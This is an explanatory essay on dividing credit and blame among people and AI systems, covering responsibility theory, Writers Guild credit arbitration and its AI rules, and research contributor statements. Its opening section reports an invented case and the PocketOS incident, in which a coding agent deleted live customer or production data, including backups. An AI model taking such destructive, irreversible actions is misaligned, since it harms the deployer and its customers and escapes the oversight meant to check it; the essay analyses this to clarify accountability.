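# Allocating credit and blame for the work of mixed human and AI teams

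## What does it mean to divide credit and blame between people and AI systems?

Dividing credit and blame means deciding who gets recognition for a piece of work and who has to answer for the harm it does. Film studios, hospitals and research laboratories have long had to make these decisions about people. AI systems complicate them because a program can now do much of the work, but it owes no duties and pays no damages. Philosophers, lawyers and software researchers have studied the problem, often using the same words in different senses.

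### Who takes part in an agentic workflow

In an agentic workflow, an AI system plans and carries out steps itself, while people set goals, grant permissions or approve actions. An agent can open files, write a code change, run it and delete things, whereas a chatbot that suggests a line of code leaves the programmer to paste it in. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. The two can vary separately, so an agent on a tight script can still wreck a database if it has permission to write to one.

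The developer is the company that builds the AI system, the deployer is the organisation that uses it, and the operator is the person who directs or supervises it on the job. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a law firm's summary of the first version of the framework, lists these three and end users as the parties among whom responsibilities need to be allocated. The deployer usually also has someone who decides what the agent may access or change, and someone who reviews its proposed actions before it takes them.

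### An invented case: the deleted customer records

At a fictitious retailer, an engineer asks a coding agent to remove unused storage. The agent proposes deleting live customer records. Two reviewers are on duty, and only one needs to approve. Both approve within a minute, and the agent deletes the records. The platform team, which runs the company's shared computing systems, had earlier given the agent broad permissions. The default settings from the agent's developer allowed this. Management had also set a speed target.

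So the retailer is the deployer and the engineer is the operator, while the platform team set the permissions.

A similar case occurred in April 2026, when a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Leib (2026) reported this from the founder's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS later recovered its data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the cloud provider, Railway, let the same command wipe the backups. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway therefore all had a part in the deletion.

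The hasty approvals are realistic too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when time was short. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that approving an action also differs from reviewing code, because the action's effects may never appear in the code. The retailer did have the kind of checkpoint that IMDA recommends. IMDA's guidance gives deleting a database as an example of a step that needs human approval, and it also recommends monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent. Anyone who checks those figures should notice one-minute approvals.

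### Kinds of responsibility

Who was responsible for the loss depends on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these, since a person has it if they were a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. The obvious test is whether the loss would have happened without that person. Oddly, neither reviewer was a cause by this test, because either approval alone would have released the deletion. Porter and colleagues prefer the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The agent's proposal, the broad permissions and the first reviewer's approval were together sufficient for the deletion, but would not have been without that approval.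 The first reviewer is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Management's speed target is harder to classify, since it counts as a cause only if the reviewers would have read the request properly without it. The test also determines only whether someone was a cause, not what percentage of the responsibility they bear.

Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. The reviewers' duty was to check, and the platform team's was to decide what an agent could safely touch. Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. In the common law of negligence, it requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach.

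Moral responsibility depends more on the person's own situation. Porter and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they caused it voluntarily, without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen it. To be blamed, they must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that others could expect of them. Reviewers working against a speed target could argue that they were under undue pressure. If the request did not make clear that the records were live, they could also argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen the outcome.

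The AI system fits only part of this scheme. It caused the deletion and it had a task, but Porter and colleagues follow the standard view that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents. It cannot owe a duty or be held responsible for breaking one. Any share of blame that people assign to the system must therefore fall on somebody else, or on nobody.

Accountability, by contrast, is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not one caused it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's description of it as a relation between an actor, who must explain, and a forum, which may question the actor, pass judgement and impose sanctions. The accountable actor may be someone who did not directly cause the harm but has enough money or a high enough position to be held to account. For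 example, the retailer's chief executive never saw the request but will still have to answer to the customers. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, for people who were already morally responsible, so readers using different definitions can agree on every fact and still disagree about who is accountable.

### Why credit and blame come apart

Suppose instead that the agent proposes the right deletions. Everyone else does what they did before, the reviewers approve the request in a minute, and the retailer's storage bill falls. People thank the engineer but not the reviewers, let alone the platform team. Yet by the NESS test, the approvals and permissions are causes of this outcome just as they were when the deletions were wrong.

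The difference comes from the conditions for praise and blame. Porter and colleagues tie blame to falling short of a duty or expected standard, and praise to meeting or exceeding one. A reviewer earns little credit for approving good work, because that is the job, but fails at the job's main purpose by approving a disaster. The engineer made a sensible request both times, which earns credit when the work succeeds and gives rather weak grounds for blame when it fails. Knowing who deserves credit for the good outcome would therefore be a poor guide to who is at fault for the bad one.

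Some of the credit may also go to the AI. A column on AIhub draws on Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a human who takes the blame for a system's failure that they had little control over. The column argues that people in this position also prevent most failures through steady corrective work, and that the AI then gets the credit for being reliable.

Developers' contracts are simpler and assign the benefits and the responsibility to the same party. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, analysed 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently give users the rights in the output and make them responsible for its correctness and legality. OpenAI's terms, for example, make users the owners of the output and require them to evaluate it. Anthropic's consumer terms cap the company's total liability at $100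 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Treude finds this arrangement coherent when a person supervises closely, but less clearly adequate when agents carry out long series of steps alone. Such terms also bind only the parties to the contract, and the retailer's customers never agreed to them.

### The problem of many hands

After the deletion, each person involved can blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to consider what each person caused and willed.

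Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, identifies responsible individuals partly by describing the harm more narrowly. Even if nobody is responsible for "a massive oil spill", somebody may well be responsible for skipping the usual precautions at the well. Likewise, no single person or team at the retailer may be responsible for "the loss of the records", but the platform team plainly did give an agent the power to delete live data. An executive who did not foresee a particular slip can also be responsible for it if slips of that sort are common enough for any competent person to expect them.

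Even so, Thompson thinks some harm will be left over, because an organisation can do more damage than its members, taken together, can fairly answer for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such claims of a shortfall "too quick" and attribute them mainly to faulty method. If Thompson is right, the individual shares of blame need not add up to the whole harm.

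*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) applied the problem of many hands to computing. Companies produce software without any one person deciding everything, separate groups write separate modules, the finished system depends on other systems, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. The paper also named three other barriers to accountability: the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and an industry that owned its software while disclaiming liability for it.

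Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, added that machine learning complicates the problem because developers now build on models that other companies have trained, so a single component may itself be the work of many hands. In the PocketOS case, for example, one company's agent ran on another's model. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harm through these layers as a technical problem that people can solve.

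### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible, unlike the problem of many hands, where there are too many candidates for blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues for such gaps from the premise that people can justly be held responsible only for what they could control. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. If a candle burns down the house during ordinary use, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

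Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it was installed. No one can remove such errors beforehand, because the lift learns by making them. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and concluded that morality and law would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

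Agents that run on language models can also be unpredictable because, as IMDA notes, they may misread what the user wants or drift from their earlier plans. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) extends this worry to systems that combine components from several sources. In such systems, developers, maintainers of add-on skills and platform operators all contribute to an outcome, in proportions that nobody designed, and no single party contributes enough to be culpable.

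The main reply is that the responsibility gap doesn't exist, or is much smaller than it looks. Porter and colleagues report several versions of this reply. One is that senior people, such as military commanders, keep enough control to be responsible. Another is that a gap arises only when a system behaves in ways nobody foresaw, and that even then responsibility traces back to the people who chose to take the risk. Matthias himself accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warning.

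The reply seems right about the retailer's loss. Perhaps no one could have predicted that the agent would pick those records on that day. But deleting the wrong thing is an ordinary hazard when an agent has broad deletion rights, and the platform team could have withheld those rights. The reviewers could also have stopped the deletion if both had refused. This is a case of many hands, and it would be hard to defend the conclusion that nobody was responsible.

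Assigning duties in advance could close much of any gap that remains. Thompson proposes naming particular people to oversee an organisation's structure, so that after the next failure "we will know whom to blame". He cites as a warning the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks, which declined to blame individuals and so left reformers guessing which offices to redesign. For AI agents, IMDA similarly advises organisations to define each actor's responsibilities clearly, including those of outside vendors, because having many actors diffuses accountability.

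The weakness of this remedy is that it may assign a duty that nobody can perform. Porter and colleagues hold that a role is fair only if it is clear, suited to its context, feasible, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A role that requires someone to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds is not feasible. The retailer's reviewers had to be both careful and fast, and those duties seem to conflict.

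It may also be impossible to tell afterwards whether anyone performed the duty. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding agents with the terms that govern them. They found no record that would show a user had done the checking the terms require. A stored approval is evidence that someone with authority approved, but not of what that person understood. Sometimes there may be no such person. Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates changes itself and records the result as an approval, while its terms leave the user responsible for the evaluation.

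Naming people in advance can therefore settle who must answer for a failure, but not how much blame each should bear when several of them failed at once. Screenwriters' guilds and research journals have a similar problem with credit, and they have working procedures for dividing it among many contributors. Could such institutions also divide accountability for a loss like the retailer's?

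## How does a writers' guild decide who is credited?

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is a pair of affiliated unions, West and East, that represent American film and television writers. Studios often hire several writers in turn to work on one film, each rewriting the previous writer's script. The guild decides which of them the film will credit as its writers. If the writers disagree, other writers settle the matter through credit arbitration, under the rules in the WGA's *Screen Credits Manual*. The current edition applies to credits that studios have proposed since the end of 2021.

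The guild gets its power to decide credits from its contract with the studios, the Minimum Basic Agreement. The WGA's *Credits Survival Guide* says that studios that sign it cannot promise a writer any particular credit, because only the guild can award one. Credits determine who receives residuals, the payments for later showings and sales of a film, and they seem to affect future pay. In *Why I changed my mind on end credits* (2021), John August, a screenwriter who served on a guild committee on credits, cites a guild review of more than a thousand film contracts. The median guaranteed payment was $140,000 for writers with no credits and $400,000 for writers with one. August attributes the difference to the credit, although writers who have earned one may be more experienced or in greater demand.

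### From the studio's proposal to a protest

When filming ends, the studio sends the guild and every participating writer a notice of tentative writing credits, together with the final shooting script. A participating writer is anyone the studio employed on the story or screenplay, or any professional writer who sold it material for the film. These writers have at least 12 business days to protest, or seven if the studio declares an emergency, and those who don't protest accept the proposed credits.

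The writers may also agree on the credits among themselves, provided they do so unanimously and before arbitration. The WGA bars the studio from suggesting the form of the credit. For example, one writer might take the story credit and share the screenplay credit with another. A credit can therefore result from a bargain rather than a measurement of who wrote what. The guild describes its credits as a "true and accurate statement of authorship", but adds that its rules and procedures determine what counts as one. It can also protest a proposed credit, whatever the writers want.

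If someone protests and the writers cannot agree, the dispute goes to arbitration. Some proposals go to arbitration even when nobody objects, including any that would credit a director or producer on a script that others also worked on, and any that would name three writers for the screenplay.

### Settling the record first

Arbiters judge only written material, so the guild must first establish what that material is. The studio hands over the drafts and any source material, such as a novel, and the writers check that everything is there. If they disagree, three members of the guild's Screen Credits Committee hold a hearing, where the writers can testify and produce documents. The panel decides whether each draft is authentic, who wrote it, where it belongs in the sequence and whether anything is missing. Its findings bind the arbiters, and writers may not contradict them when arguing for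 credit.

Such a hearing depends on good records, which the guild requires writers to keep from the start. The cover of each draft must name the first writer, everyone who has revised the script since, and the person responsible for the current revisions, however small. Writers may not remove an earlier name even if they believe none of that person's words survive. The WGA also advises them to keep proof that they delivered each draft, because arbiters may consider only material that a writer submitted to the studio.

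The guild doesn't count spoken contributions, so a producer who thinks of the ending in a meeting gets no writing credit for it. The guild also doesn't let arbiters see producers' notes. By this standard, the retailer's two reviewers would have no share in the work, because they only approved what the agent proposed.

If a later draft closely resembles an earlier one, arbiters must also assume that the later writer had access to the earlier material, and no evidence can rebut this. The writer may never have seen the earlier draft, but the WGA counts even a producer's passing remark about it as access. The rule spares arbiters a question they could hardly answer from the scripts, but it will sometimes deny people credit for things they invented.

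### Three anonymous arbiters

The guild next appoints three arbiters. Each must have been a member for at least five years or have three screen credits, and at least two of them must have served on two or more earlier committees. The writers see the list of possible arbiters beforehand and can strike a reasonable number of names without giving a reason. They never learn whom the guild picked from the rest.

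The arbiters do not learn one another's names or the writers' names either. They know the writers only as Writer A, Writer B and so on, in the order the writers worked. A writing team shares one letter, and a member who also wrote alone has another letter for that work. In a finished credit, an ampersand joins the members of a team, while "and" joins people who worked separately.

Each writer may send the arbiters a statement, preferably no longer than five pages. The guild's staff remove anything that could identify a writer, along with letters of support and any mention of a bonus that depends on the credit. They also remove irrelevant history, such as the studio approving the film after a certain draft. Writers cannot read each other's statements and so cannot respond to them. This matters less than it would in court, because the WGA does not allow arbiters to treat the statements as evidence.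 If a statement conflicts with the scripts, the scripts prevail.

The arbiters read the material separately and report their decisions. If they disagree, they discuss the case by telephone with a consultant, an experienced member who advises them on the rules. They try to reach a unanimous decision, but a majority is enough. Each arbiter then writes a summary of the reasons.

The arbiters judge how much each person contributed to the final shooting script, not how good the contribution was. A writer gets no credit for a scene that the studio dropped, however good it was. Because only material in the final script counts, the arbiters can work backwards from that one document.

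### Thresholds for the screenplay credit

A writer gets the "Screenplay by" credit by contributing a large enough percentage of the final script. The required percentage depends partly on whether the guild considers the script original. A screenplay is original, regardless of how inventive it is, if it has no assigned source material and its first writer wrote it before anyone else had written anything for the project. If one person writes an outline and another turns it into the first screenplay, the result is usually non-original. Sequels and remakes are always non-original.

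| Writer | Original screenplay | Non-original screenplay |
|---|---|---|
| First writer | More than 33% | More than 33% |
| Later writer | 50% | More than 33% |
| Later writer who is a production executive | More than 50% | More than 33% |

A production executive is anyone who also has a credit as the film's director or as a producer of any kind. The higher threshold presumably exists because such people have some control over the script and could otherwise rewrite a colleague's work to get a credit. August (2010) explained in *WGA credits proposals on the ballot* that production executives used to need 50% even on non-original scripts, while other writers needed 33%. August reported that the guild's members voted 1,237 to 197 to end this difference. The guild also once required a writing team that included a director to show "substantially more than 60%". August objected that having a co-writer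 should not change what a director has to prove, and such a team now faces the same threshold as a director writing alone.

To estimate the percentages, arbiters consider four elements of a screenplay:

- dramatic construction
- original and different scenes
- characterization or character relationships
- dialogue

Arbiters decide which elements matter most in the particular script. They may not just count lines or pages, because a writer can alter many lines of dialogue without changing anything important, or transform the film by altering a few. The WGA says this is why arbiters need professional expertise, and it advises writers against trying to quantify their contributions mathematically. The percentages are therefore less exact than they look. An arbiter who puts a writer's share at 34% is judging that it was a little over a third.

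Story is a separate credit that covers the basic narrative, idea, theme and outline of the action and characters. Arbiters may not count the same contribution towards both story and screenplay. The first writer of an original screenplay is guaranteed at least a shared story credit, however much later writers change.

The guild also allows no more than two writers to share a story credit, and normally no more than two to share a screenplay credit. Arbiters may allow a third writer on the screenplay in unusual cases. A team counts as one writer, so the number of people named can exceed these limits.

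### An example with three writers

Suppose Writer A sells a studio an original screenplay about two sisters who run a failing ferry. The studio hires Writer B, who keeps the plot but rewrites many of the scenes and much of the dialogue. Writer C, the director, makes further changes before filming. The studio proposes the credit "Written by A and B". A protests and asks for sole credit.

The arbiters decide that A contributed 35% of the final script, B 45% and C 20%, and that the story is entirely A's. A has passed the 33% threshold for a screenplay credit. B needed 50% and C needed more than 50%, so neither gets one. The WGA combines sole story credit and sole screenplay credit into "Written by", and A receives that credit alone, even though B wrote more of the script.

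If B had contributed 50% and C 15%, A and B would have shared the "Screenplay by" credit. B's name would probably have come first, since the largest contributor is usually listed first, and A would also have had sole "Story by" credit. If the script had been adapted from a novel, A and B would have shared the screenplay credit even with their original 35% and 45%, because both exceed 33%. Nobody would have received a story credit, because the story came from the novel. C's share is too small for a screenplay credit in every version.

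B would also have shared the credit if nobody had protested and the guild itself had not objected. The same work can therefore earn half the credit or none, depending on whether the case reaches the arbiters.

The thresholds don't guarantee that anyone will qualify, either. If A had contributed 30%, B 45% and C 25%, all three would have fallen short on an original script. Arbiters could presumably avoid this result by adjusting their estimates, which again suggests that they use the numbers only as a guide to their judgement.

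### Appeals and finality

B has exactly 24 hours after hearing the decision to request an appeal. Three members of the Screen Credits Committee then sit as a Policy Review Board. The WGA accepts only four grounds of appeal:

- The arbiters neglected their duty.
- Someone used undue influence on them.
- Someone misinterpreted, misapplied or violated guild policy.
- Important written material has become available that, for valid reasons, the arbiters did not have.

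B could win by showing that the arbiters had used the wrong threshold, but not by arguing that 45% should have been 50%, because the board may not reread the scripts to judge the contributions. If it did, three more writers would be giving their opinion, with no obvious reason to prefer it to the arbiters'. The board can uphold the decision, return the case to the same arbiters or have the guild appoint new ones, but it cannot award a credit itself.

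Time also limits what the board could do, because the guild has 21 business days for the whole arbitration, including any appeal. The WGA can make the result final because the studios and writers agreed in advance, in the Minimum Basic Agreement, to accept it and give up the right to seek damages or a court order over it. Writers also waive libel claims based on the proceedings. The main exception is that the guild can reopen the credits if a script changes materially after the decision and the guild receives a claim within 48 hours of the new work's completion.

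Writers who dislike what has happened to their work can ask to withdraw from the credit, but they must ask before arbitration, and they lose the payments and rights that come with the credit. Blame is different because people cannot normally decline it.

### Who gets left out

The guild's thresholds leave many writers without credit. It determined credits for 213 films in 2020, and on 69 of them a total of 185 participating writers received no credit, according to the WGA's *Screen Credits Referendum 2021* (2021), an explanation of a proposed reform. These writers could not be listed as writers on screen, in publicity or in film databases, which left what the committee behind the reform called "resume gaps". The committee complained that the end credits would name a crew member who had worked for one day but might not name a screenwriter who had worked for months.

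Television writers have less of this problem because they receive one credit for their job, such as "staff writer", and another for any script they are judged to have written. Film writers had only the credit for authorship.

The guild says it excludes people because "fewer names and fewer types of credit enhance the value of all credits". This makes sense if a credit is meant to show future employers whose film it was, since being one of two credited writers means more than being one of twelve. But a reason to limit the number of names does not explain why the guild should treat someone who wrote 45% of a script like someone who wrote 2%.

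In November 2021, members approved an "Additional Literary Material" credit with 73% in favour, as WGA East's *Members Vote Yes on Screen Credits Rule Change* (2021) announced. The credit is available to every participating writer who receives no other writing credit. WGA East's *Additional Literary Material Credit* explains that writers can decline it, that it carries no residuals, and that it does not denote authorship. Writers who have it may say they "worked on" the film, but not that they wrote it. The guild sends the names to industry databases, but each studio decides whether to print them in the film's end credits. A studio that prints them must list everyone who has not declined the credit.

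Opponents worried that studios would hire friends just to get them into the credits, or that a famous name in the end credits would overshadow a newer writer. August conceded that this might happen. The guild's main safeguard is that only people who sold or submitted written material under a guild contract qualify, which excludes most people who only discussed the script.

The reform fixes omission but not the all-or-nothing threshold. The new credit is useful because it records who took part, but it doesn't show how much each person contributed. In the ferry example, B and C would now appear together in alphabetical order, even though B wrote more than twice as much as C. B would still receive no residuals.

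Secrecy is harder to reform. The guild keeps arbiters anonymous so that they can decide without fear of retaliation or outside pressure, and they volunteer on that understanding. The concern is reasonable, because an arbiter may later need a job from one of the writers. But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot easily check whether different committees would decide the same case alike. Writers considering an appeal can read the arbiters' reasons, with the names removed, but the WGA asks them not to discuss those reasons in the press or on social media. August calls arbitration "an exhausting and imperfect process", and it is difficult to tell how imperfect it is without published decisions.

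### What happens when AI writes a draft

AI could have upset these calculations by contributing to a script without being a candidate for credit. The WGA (2023) and the studios addressed this in Article 72 of the contract that followed the 2023 writers' strike. They agreed that because AI is not a person, it cannot be a writer and its output is not "literary material", the guild's term for the written work that arbiters divide among writers. They also agreed that when a studio gives a writer unpublished AI-generated text to work from, that text does not count as source material in deciding credit.

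Both exclusions are necessary to protect the human writer. If AI text were literary material, it could take up part of the percentage the writer needs. If it were source material, like a novel, the script would count as non-original. The writer would lose the guaranteed story credit, and a later writer would need only a little over 33%, instead of 50%, to share the screenplay credit.

In an example in Article 72, a studio gives Writer A a complete AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. The studio must pay A at least the minimum for writing a screenplay, plus the extra amount due when there is no assigned material. If it later hires Writer B to revise A's version, B can be paid for a rewrite, and arbiters must take A's script into account when deciding B's credit. The guild's guidance, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, confirms that A counts as the first writer. In effect, anything kept from the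 AI's draft counts towards A's contribution.

The same applies when writers choose to use AI themselves with the studio's consent. The script is their literary material, even if it includes AI-generated text. Studios cannot require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, and studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers. They also promised not to publish AI text just so that it would count as source material and get around the rule.

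The human writer's credit is therefore not reduced by the AI's contribution. A writer who made modest changes to a good AI draft could receive sole credit for the screenplay, whereas a person who had written the same draft would have shared the credit. Sole credit would then be misleading about who or what produced the words. The guild seems to have accepted this to protect writers' pay and status, which the studios could otherwise have reduced by generating a first draft and hiring people to fix it. Research journals also refuse to list AI systems as authors, but they are more concerned with who will answer for the work.

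The WGA may not yet have had to apply the rule to many films. Written By, the guild's magazine, reported that after meeting every major studio under the 2023 contract, the guild had seen no evidence that studios were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on such scripts. That was before the 2026 contract, which runs until May 1, 2030. The new contract keeps all of the 2023 protections and also requires studios to notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system.

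## What do research contribution statements record, and who answers for the whole?

Research journals also have to decide whose names go on shared work, but they attach a duty to the credit. If a study's results turn out to be wrong or invented, its authors have to explain what happened, possibly years later and for a part of the work that someone else did. Journals have two tools that could help. A contribution statement is a published record of what each person did, and a guarantor is a named contributor who answers for the whole work, including the parts others did.

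### The proposal to replace authors

In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed both contribution statements and guarantors, who answer for the whole work. They wanted medical journals to list contributors instead of authors and describe what each had done. A list of authors tells readers very little about who did what. It may include a department head who did almost nothing and omit the person who did the statistics. If fraud comes to light, each author can blame another.

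Under the proposal, contributors would get credit for their own part and answer for it. Some would also be guarantors, who had contributed substantially and made an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project. Guarantors would organise, oversee and double-check the work before publication, as well as answer for the whole project afterwards.

Suppose four people publish a drug trial. Ana designs it and writes the first draft, Ben takes the blood measurements, and Chloe analyses them. Dev, who runs the laboratory, finds the money and oversees the project. Ben makes up some of his measurements. Rennie, Yank and Emanuel would have Ben answer for the measurements. If Dev were the guarantor, he would have to explain why his checks had missed the made-up ones.

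Journals began describing contributions but kept their author lists. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, strongly encourages editors to publish what each person contributed. But ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* still centers on authorship, and the medical database MEDLINE takes its list of authors from the names under the title. Universities promote people largely on the citations their papers receive. Anyone who gave up authorship to be listed as a contributor would have risked being left out of both MEDLINE's author list and the citation counts.

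The guarantor role was less widely adopted. Some journals ask for a guarantor, but ICMJE's authorship criteria do not require one. ICMJE does describe a corresponding author, who deals with the journal and should be available after publication to respond to criticism. The corresponding author needn't have checked anyone else's work and can delegate much of the paperwork.

### Fourteen kinds of work

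Researchers wrote early contribution statements in their own words. Many journals now use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that came into general use in 2015. It became an American national standard in 2022.

| Role | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall research goals |
| Methodology | Designing methods and models |
| Software | Writing and testing code |
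| Validation | Checking that results can be reproduced |
| Formal analysis | Statistical, mathematical or computational analysis |
| Investigation | Doing experiments or collecting data |
| Resources | Providing materials, patients, instruments or computing |
| Data curation | Cleaning, labelling and preserving data |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft |
| Writing – review and editing | Criticising and revising the draft |
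| Visualization | Preparing charts and other displays |
| Supervision | Leading and overseeing the research, including mentoring |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining the money |

One person can have several roles, and people can share a role. In the drug trial, Ana would be listed under conceptualization, methodology and original draft, Ben under investigation, Chloe under formal analysis, and Dev under supervision and funding acquisition.

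A journal can also record whether someone's part in a role was lead, equal or supporting. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents, and *CRediT*, a technical specification from the physics publisher IOP Publishing, both treat these degrees as optional. If a student had helped Ben, Ben could be listed as lead for investigation and the student as supporting. But the degrees only compare people within a role, so a reader can't use them to judge whether Ben's lead in investigation was worth more than Ana's in conceptualization.

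Contribution statements have the advantage of being recorded as a paper is finished. McNutt and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*, urged journals to adopt CRediT, partly because researchers who confirm their roles at that point will probably be more accurate than those who try to remember them years later. They also describe their work before they know whether it will lead to a prize or an investigation.

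Most papers still lack such a record. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, cite a study that found CRediT roles in 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024 whose full text it could search. Many journals collect the roles only as a paragraph at the end of the paper, which databases cannot easily use. The roles have not changed since 2015, although AI now does some of the work they describe. Hosseini and colleagues, who include members of the committee that manages CRediT, say it lacks the resources for a revision. They also doubt any single list could satisfy every field.

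NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, the official definitions from the American standards body for publishing, warn that CRediT "is not designed to determine authorship". It isn't designed to determine fault either. Ben's entry would read "investigation" whether he had measured the blood or invented the numbers. A contribution statement helps an investigator decide whom to question first, but somebody still has to find out what went wrong and who should have prevented it.

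Two of the roles, validation and supervision, resemble the guarantor's job. Validation covers checking the results, and Hosseini and colleagues' examples of supervision include ensuring the quality of the work and promoting research integrity. But these roles describe what a person did and do not commit that person to answering for the rest of the work. An empty role is also hard to interpret. Nobody in the drug trial is credited with validation, which could mean that nobody checked Ben's data, or that Dev checked it and counted that as supervision.

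### What authors agree to answer for

ICMJE supplies the commitment that CRediT lacks. It recommends that journals require every author to meet four criteria:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the work or reviewed its intellectual content critically.
3. They approved the final version.
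4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Everyone who meets all four ICMJE authorship criteria should be an author. ICMJE also wants anyone who meets the first to have a chance to meet the others, so that a senior researcher cannot exclude a junior one by withholding the draft.

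Under the fourth criterion, Ana agrees to help investigate Ben's inventions, which is accountability in the sense of a duty to explain. She does not agree to take the blame for them. But ICMJE also expects authors to know which colleagues were responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in the integrity of those colleagues' work. It doesn't specify how much checking this confidence requires. Chloe worked with the numbers and might have noticed something odd about them, but Ana probably had to trust Ben.

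Making every author accountable for the whole paper stops any of them from taking the credit while disowning the work. It may also recreate the problem of many hands, because each author can assume that another has checked the paper. A guarantor would reduce this risk, provided they had the time and skill to check it.

The criteria might not even make Dev answerable for the paper. ICMJE does not count funding or the general supervision of a research group as sufficient for authorship, so Dev qualifies only if he also helped with the design or data and worked on the draft. Otherwise his name belongs in the acknowledgments. This rule is reasonable for credit, since heads of laboratories could otherwise put their names on everything their staff produce, but it is awkward for accountability. Dev was in the best position to require checks on Ben's measurements, yet he would have made no promise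 to answer for them. The retailer's managers, who set the speed target, were in a similar position. A procedure for identifying who did the work will tend to leave out those who set the conditions for it.

In January, ICMJE (2026) made the authors' promise easier to keep by adding a recommendation that all authors be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors did so. Ana may never look at Ben's measurements, but no one can now reasonably ask her to vouch for data that a sponsor won't let her see. The same principle would help the retailer's reviewers, who could hardly answer for a deletion if the request didn't show which records it would remove.

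### Disputes over how much each person did

Neither CRediT nor the four criteria specify how much someone must contribute to become an author, and ICMJE concedes that contribution statements leave open how much work is enough and of what quality. *What senior academics can do to support reproducible and open research* recommends moving from authorship to contributorship. It also finds ICMJE's guidance inadequate on who should be first, last or corresponding author, on how to assign responsibility for the research, and on large collaborations.

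Disputes over research credit are common. *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool in resolving authorship disputes* (Partin and Hosseini, 2025) cites a survey of 4,267 researchers by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, in which 40% reported problems with other people taking credit for their work. ICMJE tells editors to refer such disputes to the institution where the research took place rather than arbitrate them. Partin and Hosseini describe the procedure that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses for its own researchers, which is the nearest thing in these sources to the writers' guild's credit arbitration.

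The researchers first try to agree among themselves, with help from an ombudsman if they want it. This stage lasts no more than three months unless everyone agrees to extend it. Any of them can end it at any time by emailing the institution's research integrity officer. This option matters most to junior researchers, because the senior author otherwise makes the final decision.

A neutral fact-finder then collects evidence. Each party fills in a spreadsheet of the 14 CRediT roles with what every researcher on the paper did, and can add notes. A second spreadsheet lists the paper's figures, and the parties indicate who acquired, analysed and interpreted the data in each one. The fact-finder may also ask when researchers collected the data. The dates can show, for example, that someone designed the project and then left, while others did the experiments and wrote the draft.

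The fact-finder can also interview people and read drafts, emails and laboratory records, while the guild's arbiters may consider only the scripts. The NIH needs the wider evidence because a finished paper shows much less about who did the work than a finished screenplay does.

A senior official, usually the scientific director of the corresponding author's institute, decides who is listed as an author and in what order. The decision binds the researchers, although they can appeal to two higher officials. If they ignore it, the NIH can ask the journal to correct or withdraw the paper. Unlike the guild's arbiters, who are anonymous colleagues of the writers, this official is a manager whose name is known. That makes the decision easier to question, but a junior researcher may doubt that a scientific director will side against the head of a laboratory.

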